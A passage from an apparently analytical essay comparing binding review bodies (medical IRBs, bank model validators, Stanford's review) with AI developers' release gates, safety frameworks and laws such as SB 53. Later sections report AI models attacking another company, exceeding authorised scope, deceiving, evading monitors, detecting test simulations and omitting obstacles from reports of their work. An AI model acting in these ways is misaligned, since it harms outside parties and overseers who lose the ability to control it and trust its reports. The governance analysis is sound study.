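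As the theory of gatekeepers suggests, compliance staff have the best chance of stopping a launch when it needs something only they can supply, such as a signature or, as at Twitter, access to a system. Their chances improve if a regulator is already watching the company and if they see the project before the company has spent much on it. If a willing engineer or an automated questionnaire can provide the approval instead, a determined executive can bypass compliance staff without breaking any approval rule.

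How often compliance teams stop projects is still unknown. Meta's quarterly reports to its assessor must list privacy decisions, which might show how many products its reviewers rejected, but the company does not have to publish the reports.

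## Binding review in medical research, universities and banks

Ethics reviewers in technology companies usually apply open-ended principles, and managers can usually ignore their judgments. When a reviewer loses an argument, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the vague standard or the reviewer's lack of power. American medical research helps separate these causes. Its review committees also apply open-ended ethical criteria, but a hospital or university cannot overrule their refusal.

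### Ethical opinions that bind

In the United States, such a committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). A hospital that wants to use a federal grant to test a sedative on elderly patients must follow the Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal agencies (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). The hospital cannot start until an IRB has approved the study. The IRB needs at least five members, including one who is not mainly concerned with science and one with no other connection to the hospital. For a full review, a majority of the members present must vote in favour.

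The members must decide whether the risks to patients are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits" and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. They must also decide whether the choice of patients is "equitable". The rule has no formula for either judgment, and sensible people could disagree about how many falls are acceptable in exchange for a better sedative.

Section 46.109 of the federal regulations lets the IRB approve the study, require changes or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must explain why in writing and let the researcher respond. Under section 46.112, the hospital's officials can reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. Section 46.113 lets the IRB suspend or end a study if the researchers don't follow the IRB's requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to patients.

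A hospital usually appoints the members of its institutional review board (IRB), so they are not fully independent. But the hospital cannot avoid review by closing the IRB, because its research would then need another board's approval. A federal department can waive the rules for some research, though it normally has to publish a justification.

### The suspension at Johns Hopkins

An institution that receives federal research money must also give the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules. The government can restrict or suspend that assurance, as it did with Johns Hopkins University's in 2001.

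In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study that a Johns Hopkins institutional review board (IRB) had approved. In July the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at the university's medical institutions. The office criticised the IRB for missing published evidence that the drug could damage the lungs. Hopkins called the suspension unwarranted but submitted a plan to correct the problems, and the office began letting research resume within days.

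Hopkins was then receiving about $300 million a year from the National Institutes of Health, more than any other university. In the cost model, the penalty for ignoring an IRB can therefore be far larger than the gain from any project it refuses. The government can also punish an institution for a review that was too lenient, as it did in this case, which gives managers a reason to want a careful IRB.

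### How often committees refuse

American IRBs must record their votes and reasons, but the Common Rule does not require them to publish their refusal rates. Studies of committees in other countries mostly report few refusals and many requests for changes.

An Italian committee gave 822 opinions between 2014 and 2018. It rejected 20 proposals, or 2.4%, and asked for revisions in 45.5% of cases, according to *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*. The committee at a Thai faculty of tropical medicine did not approve 2% of clinical studies and deferred another 13% (*Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*). *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that the committee rejected none of 138 applications but attached recommendations to more than 40% of them.

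Counts of formal rejections miss some of the projects that review stops. The Israeli military's committee rejected 19 proposals between 2013 and 2015, but staff had turned away 13 others with "insurmountable flaws" before the committee met (*Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*). Records from 25 French committees in 1994 listed 16 rejected protocols and 48 that researchers withdrew before approval (*The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*). Some of those withdrawals may have been unrelated to ethics.

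One committee did not approve a much larger share of proposals, 56 of 215 (26%), according to *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review*. That share isn't directly comparable with an American refusal rate, because 50 of the 56 were in the committee's expedited procedure. Under the American rules, a reviewer using an expedited procedure can approve a study, but only a full meeting can disapprove it.

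A technology company's panel could refuse only one project in fifty and still have as much power as some of these committees. Microsoft's reports don't give a refusal rate. The figure would be useful, but a low one would not prove that the company's review was weak. The changes reviewers required would also matter. The Italian committee most often asked for legal and administrative corrections, clearer information for patients, or better privacy protection. Fewer than half of its requests for revision were major. Clearer information can matter a great deal to a patient deciding whether to take part, but some of the other corrections may have improved little beyond the paperwork.

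### Inconsistent, slow and sometimes paid by the applicant

Open-ended criteria can lead committees to opposite conclusions about the same study. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described an observational study that researchers submitted to 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it an expedited review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. It is unlikely that patients at that last site faced dangers that patients at the other 42 did not. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals.

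Since January 2020, the Common Rule has generally required a study conducted at several American institutions to rely on one institutional review board (IRB). This prevents contradictory decisions about the same study, but makes the choice of IRB more important. The lead institution can propose one, but the federal agency paying for the study must approve it.

Review also takes time. In the French study, the median time to approval was 16 days when the committee asked for no changes, 27 days when it asked for minor changes, and 48 days when it asked for major ones. A seven-week wait matters less to a drug trial that will run for years than to a software team that releases an update every fortnight.

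Some IRBs are businesses that sell reviews to companies and researchers. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, then submitted a risky study to three commercial IRBs. Two rejected it. The third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously and closed soon after the GAO exposed the test. Section 46.112 alone would not have stopped a real company from trying Coast after another IRB refused, because it requires approval from "an IRB", which need not be the first one asked.

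The GAO found in 2023 that independent IRBs' share of reviews of investigational drug research had risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. These IRBs may be faster and more expert than a hospital's volunteers, but they face the gatekeeper's problem that Partnoy described, since a strict reviewer can lose customers to a lenient one. A law that made an AI ethics board's refusal binding would have to prevent companies from shopping for a more lenient board.

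### Why product tests mostly escape

A technology company can run an experiment on millions of people without IRB review. The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, pays for or regulates, and most product tests are privately funded. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of a chatbot to see which one keeps users longer can say it only wants to improve its product.

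Even a large experiment can fall outside university review if a company runs it, as Facebook's study of emotions shows. In January 2012, the company reduced the number of positive or negative posts that some users saw, to find out whether this changed the mood of what they wrote. The study covered 689,003 people. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014, many users were angry that nobody had asked for their consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its institutional review board (IRB) did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

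Some AI products are subject to binding review. Food and Drug Administration regulations for research on drugs and medical devices give institutional review boards the same power to disapprove studies, according to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. A company that tests a diagnostic AI on patients may therefore need a board's approval even if it funds the study itself.

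Extending the Common Rule to every technology company would not solve the problem, because under the rule IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. An IRB could ask whether volunteers had agreed to let the hypothetical interview software analyse their faces, but it could not refuse the study on the ground that employers would later use the software to reject nervous applicants. It would also have to leave aside objections like that of Axon's board, which concerned how police departments would use a Taser drone after the pilot. None of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed described an IRB as enough to govern AI, partly because many data projects are exempt and IRBs are not designed to monitor a system for years after its launch.

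### Stanford withholds the money

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to consider the harms to society that IRBs must ignore. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with the grant programme of the university's institute for human-centered AI.

Researchers who apply for a grant write a short statement about how their project could harm society or particular groups, and how they will reduce the risk. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or further discussion. The institute releases the money only after the researchers complete the review.

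In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It followed up with the researchers on ten of the smaller proposals and eventually cleared all 41. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups, data that did not represent everyone affected, and unintended uses of the research.

In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. Because so few people responded, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Researchers who depend on a university for grants may also hesitate to criticize its procedures, and the team that evaluated the review had helped create it.

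These results show that academics will accept a compulsory discussion of harm to society, but not that the panel could have stopped a project its researchers were determined to pursue. The panel refused no projects, and researchers could have looked for money elsewhere. Still, the review came early enough to affect a project's design, because researchers had to think about harm before spending the grant.

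### Bank staff who challenge other people's models

Banks differ in that their own employees check their models. A bank may use one model to decide who gets a loan and another to estimate how much it could lose in a crash. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how banks should check such models in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number.

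The guidance's main principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on three things:

- Incentives: the people who validate a model should generally not have built it or have a stake in its approval, and the bank can tie their pay to the quality of their checks.
- Competence: they need to understand both the mathematics and the business that will use the model.
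- Influence: they need explicit authority, high standing in the bank or support from senior managers, so that somebody acts on what they find.

A validator reviewing a model that predicts which borrowers will default would examine its assumptions and data, then compare its forecasts with what borrowers actually did. If the developers had used data only from years of economic growth, the model might badly underestimate defaults in a recession. The guidance said that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until they were fixed. If they could not be fixed within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. The guidance also said that risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and that any temporary exception should have limits.

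The guidance also recommended judging influence partly by whether validation had led the bank to change its models. This is close to Waldman's test of whether privacy work changes the product. The guidance warned against relying on a model's users to find its faults, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

Both of the financial boards that Hadley and colleagues studied had binding authority. Every model needed the board's approval by consensus, and riskier models received closer scrutiny. The reviewers were model risk officers who did this as part of their jobs. One financial interviewee said that a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. Binding review therefore need not delay every product for months, although two organisations cannot represent a whole industry.

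### What changed for banks in 2026

In April 2026 American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with enough standing to bring about changes. But it contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The new sections on validation and governance omit SR 11-7's advice to reject a model with severe deficiencies and its statement that control staff should have authority to restrict models.

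The older document was also officially guidance, but banks had good reason to treat it as more than advice. The GAO concluded that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Before 2026, a validator who objected to a model could say that the bank's examiners expected someone to deal with the objection. Validators can still make the same technical argument, but with less support from the regulator.

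The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which can act on their own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use them. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. It calls them "super intelligence", a term that an executive order had introduced for AI in general. OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. It says, for example, that a simple agent allowed to make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. But the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

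Banks may keep their old procedures anyway, since a bad model can lose them a lot of money. If their validators still reject models several years from now, that would suggest a company's own interests can sustain a strong internal check. If rejections become rare even though the models haven't improved, the validators' authority probably depended on the regulator.

### Why technology companies may not get the same result

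IRBs are strong evidence that ethical judgment can stop a project even when it is subjective. Their members disagree and make mistakes, but a hospital must obey a refusal because the law makes the committee's judgment binding without reducing ethics to a checklist. A legislature could similarly prohibit the launch of some AI products without an independent committee's approval.

But an AI committee would have a harder question to answer than an IRB, which mainly considers the people who take part in one study and who can be asked for their consent. A committee judging a chatbot would have to consider millions of users, as well as people who never use it but whom others might use it to deceive or harass. Its members would probably disagree even more than the IRBs did about the veterans' study, and a wrong refusal could keep a useful product from far more people.

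Bank validators have an easier question to answer because they can compare a model's forecasts with later losses. Their check is mainly meant to protect the bank itself. A lending model can predict defaults accurately and still treat some applicants unfairly. Stopping that model would require a fairness rule or an ethical standard in addition to a test of accuracy.

The government could stop paying for thousands of Hopkins studies at once, whereas a technology company pays for most of its own projects. The company could copy Stanford by holding back a project's budget or computing power until reviewers had finished. That would give the reviewers real power over a product team, but the chief executive could still release the money for a project she badly wanted.

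## Release gates at the developers of the most capable models

OpenAI has a committee that can refuse a release even if the chief executive wants it. The committee is the last stage of a release gate that begins with tests of what a model can do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have gates, but more is public about OpenAI's, partly because several of the company's current and former leaders testified in a lawsuit in 2026.

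### How OpenAI's gate works

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). The company tests a new model in each area and compares the results with two thresholds.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical threshold could create new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

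OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it, because it could do serious damage from inside the company.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews the test results and the safeguards. It can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the decision.

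Capability thresholds are less open to dispute than a principle such as "be socially beneficial", because testers can check whether a model produces a working attack. But the group must then judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and "sufficiently" is as vague as most ethical principles. OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

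In 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board of directors, which places it above management. The Decoder reported that its members were Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year.

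The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025).

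The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. In the cost model, this rule removes G, the gain from the launch, from the directors' calculation. The rule is hard to enforce because a director worried about revenue can argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfil its mission.

### The five questions put to OpenAI's committee

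Kolter has described a "final review" by the committee before a release, so OpenAI apparently must submit important models to it. It is less clear whether OpenAI must also submit training runs and internal tests. The committee's rights cover "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published a definition of those words, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Lawyers at two advocacy groups that consider the reorganisation a loss for the public wrote that report.

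A refusal formally binds the company. The lawyers describe a contractual right of approval, though the contract is secret. Kolter has described the power in weaker terms, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

No manager can override the committee, but the nonprofit's full board might be able to, since boards can usually replace the members of their own committees. In September 2026 all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the board of the company whose models the committee reviews. They included Altman and the committee's other three members. Two directors who had joined that summer ran businesses that were significant OpenAI customers. The agreements set a late October deadline for a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but about a month beforehand OpenAI had not named one.

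OpenAI would find it difficult to dissolve the committee quietly, because it promised two attorneys general that it would keep the committee and must give them advance notice of significant governance changes. Google, by contrast, needed nobody's permission to close its external council after nine days.

If OpenAI released a model against the committee's refusal, it would break those promises, and the attorneys general could take it to court. The published commitments don't specify a fine, so the legal consequences are hard to estimate. Openly defying the committee would probably also alarm customers and investors.

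The committee's greatest weakness is probably a lack of information. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff of their own. Kolter testified in 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company. He is allowed to attend the company's board meetings and receive the information its directors receive, which helps only if managers have told the directors about a problem. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has a great deal of formal authority but may have little real authority.

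### Launches that skipped or nearly skipped a review

OpenAI's earlier gate was a deployment safety board that it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it. The launch was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

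A second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. It came up in the spring of 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When she checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, his account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

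Accounts also differ on whether the model skipped the review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer contended OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without one. But according to Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, Murati made sure the model in question went through the board anyway. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)), but the trial was about whether they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati.

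If Murati's account is right, the review constrained Altman to some extent, because he would not have needed to cite the lawyers if he could have ignored it. But that constraint depended on a senior colleague being suspicious enough to call the general counsel. An engineer who heard the same thing from Altman would probably have believed him.

### The directors who dismissed the chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, a director, testified that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not a single decision (Lopatto (2026)). She had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. The directors had the legal authority to stop any product, but they could use it only on products they knew about.

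Altman returned after five days, following an employee protest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Murati had complaints about Altman but supported his return because she believed the company might fall apart (Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats when he came back, Fortune (2026) reported.

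Google's employees had used the same kind of pressure in 2018 to end the company's work on Project Maven. At OpenAI, this pressure helped the chief executive. Nobody had the legal right to override the directors, but the company could not operate without its staff, who could work elsewhere. A committee with a binding veto could face the same problem if it blocked a model that employees supported.

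However, dismissing a chief executive is much more drastic than delaying a model, and the directors explained their decision poorly. Employees might well accept a month's delay if a committee could show them a failed test.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for more data had delayed a model many other times. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

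This is the best evidence that a committee outside management has delayed models at a leading AI developer. The informal delays also show that a committee can hold up a model just by asking for evidence before its final review.

Kolter's testimony leaves out how long the delays lasted, which models they affected and whether management had planned to go ahead. The lack of resistance may mean that managers respected the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. If management has never seriously opposed the committee, the committee has not yet shown that it could prevail.

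### What nobody stopped before the Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Employees had missed or underestimated several warning signs. In May a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later.

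*Not For Private Gain*, which reconstructs this history from OpenAI's technical report and other accounts, argues that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring models inside the company, but its monitors were not running on the tests involved. The warnings do look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time.

Technical staff let the tests continue while dealing with what looked like a technical problem. Nobody has said publicly whether Kolter's committee knew about the earlier failures. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

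A release gate works poorly in a case like this because the danger comes before anyone proposes a release. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company put stricter controls on customers' use of its models than on its own tests.

### The Astra slowdown and release

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident. On 6 August it then concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. The next day it announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during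 training and tests.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

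The slowdown led OpenAI to restrict Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A new monitoring system could stop the model mid-task, and OpenAI warned that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Before OpenAI staff could use new versions widely, those versions had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what people have authorised (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)).

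OpenAI's 2025 framework set no specific safeguards for Critical models, because the company had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before they were added, so OpenAI worked out the standard, applied it and decided that its own product had passed, all within a month. Rules written in 2025 might have fitted Astra badly, but they would have been harder to adjust to suit a launch date.

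In one of OpenAI's tests before the release, researchers gave models a difficult task and tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

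A few weeks later Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently elsewhere. The two sets of tests measured different things, but reviewers who had seen only OpenAI's honeypot test would have had incomplete evidence about the model's behaviour.

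### A second pause and a cancelled model

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later, it paused the training of its latest models. The company said that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

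The following Monday OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was too willing to go beyond what users had asked (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on an evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and another of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

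OpenAI gave up more with this decision than companies did in the other cases. The model was to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI gave up only an improvement to its flagship product, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and planned to build later versions from the same base model.

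On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model was rated Critical in cybersecurity and was the first OpenAI had released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement rating but expected its safeguards to fail in the cases that matter most.

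The new model's failure to report obstacles resembles one of the problems that stopped GPT-6.1, though the evaluations may have differed and it may have failed less badly. OpenAI has not published a pass mark that would let outsiders compare the two decisions.

### Who made the decisions

| Decision | Who made it, as far as is public | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of GPT-4 in India, before the joint board's review | Microsoft | The launch became one of the directors' concerns about Altman |
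| Dismissal of Altman, November 2023 | The nonprofit's directors | Altman returned after five days |
| Two formal requests for delay, before May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI complied without resistance, according to Kolter |
| Continued tests before the Hugging Face incident, June and July 2026 | Technical staff | The attack, then a two-week pause in some training |
| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | OpenAI, under its own framework | Release on 3 September with more safeguards |
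| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI, which named no person or committee | The company promised to resume only with additional safeguards |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, which named no committee; Jain explained the reasons | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

There have been several expensive halts, but no reviewer is known to have stopped a model that OpenAI's leaders were determined to release. Altman publicly defended the August slowdown as something the company had always said it would do. Under the framework, the company's leaders make the final decision after the Safety Advisory Group gives its recommendation, so they probably made or approved the later halts too. Kolter's committee may have pressed for some of them in private.

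The halts are still some evidence against the simplest version of the cost model, in which a company gives up revenue only when a regulator threatens it. No regulator is known to have ordered any of them. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution after the summer's incidents. Its models had attacked another company, which had reported the attack to law enforcement, and lawmakers were pressing AI developers to slow down. Another serious incident could have hurt OpenAI much more than a late product, so its leaders may have been cautious either on principle or to protect the company.

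### Anthropic's gate without a promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to inform the board of directors and a trust that helps choose its members, but they didn't need either body's approval to release the model.

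Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). The argument is serious because a pause by the most careful developer might mainly help the least careful one, and the careful developer would lose the revenue that pays for its safety research.

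But Anthropic will almost always have a competitor that has not stopped, so the argument applies in nearly every situation the promise was meant to cover. Without the promise, an employee who thinks training should stop can no longer point to a written commitment and must persuade executives that a pause would do more good than harm. Google's reviewers of military projects lost a similar advantage when the company removed its pledge on weapons.

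Axios reported that Anthropic called in June for a global pause in AI development. This is consistent with its change of policy, because a global pause would not let a rival take the lead, though no company can bring one about alone.

In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic published a 186-page report saying it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic may have been right about its own models. It had also disclosed in July that some of them had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, although Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's incident more serious.

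Anthropic has limited releases instead. It restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, and released a safer version in June 2026. Dianne Penn, one of its product leaders, called that release "deliberately more conservative". A restricted release lets a company earn money and help some defenders while keeping the riskiest capabilities from most users. It does much less to reduce the dangers of a model during training, the stage the dropped promise covered.

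### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In the 2025 versions, a team whose model reaches one of these levels must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council is one of the bodies that may review the response to a dangerous capability.

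A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developers, an advantage most ethics teams lack. But the people who judge it work for Google, which has no agreements like those that protect Kolter's committee. Outsiders also know little about how the councils have used their power. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. It had also called Bard an experiment when it launched the chatbot over its reviewers' objections.

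### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, now requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines such risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026).

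SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds and safeguards. If a developer writes that it will not release a certain kind of model without a particular protection, California's attorney general can penalise it for releasing one anyway. A safety employee can therefore cite the company's written commitment as an enforceable rule, much as a privacy officer cites the GDPR.

The penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation. If a launch were worth $50 million, and breaking the law were certain to bring a $1 million penalty and $5 million in reputational damage, a company would still launch. The law probably works more through publicity, lawsuits and executives' reluctance to break a law openly.

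Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, claiming that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group said the company had not applied the special safeguards its framework required. The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI's framework is public and specific.

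The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A company can show that it does so by signing the EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories write a safety framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office and agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model.

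Laws like these give a company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold, and it does not assign the Safety Advisory Group to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. It says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside testers, whereas under the older framework OpenAI works with them. It also applies mostly to models OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally.

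OpenAI can fairly answer that a document written for two laws need only cover what those laws require, and that the older framework remains in force. The company followed that framework in August, when it paused work on Astra. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can rewrite it at any time, and it was already doing so that month. SB 53 probably did not oblige the company to keep the promise that mattered most in Astra's case.

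SB 53 may therefore protect a company's weaker promises better than its stronger ones. Legislators could avoid this by setting minimum thresholds and safeguards themselves, but they would have to keep up with the models, which reached OpenAI's Critical level before the company had finished its rules for that level.

### Whether an American authority can block a release

Neither SB 53 nor the agreements over OpenAI's reorganisation give an American official the power to approve a model before its release. California's attorney general can seek penalties after a violation of SB 53. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce OpenAI's commitments, but the company's committee decides whether to halt a release. The FTC can act against a product that deceives or harms consumers, usually after launch.

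The federal government has relied on requests. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. The administration was then developing a process for evaluating models before release. It had briefed some companies on the process, but they still did not know how long a review would take, who would carry it out or what would count as a sufficient risk to national security.

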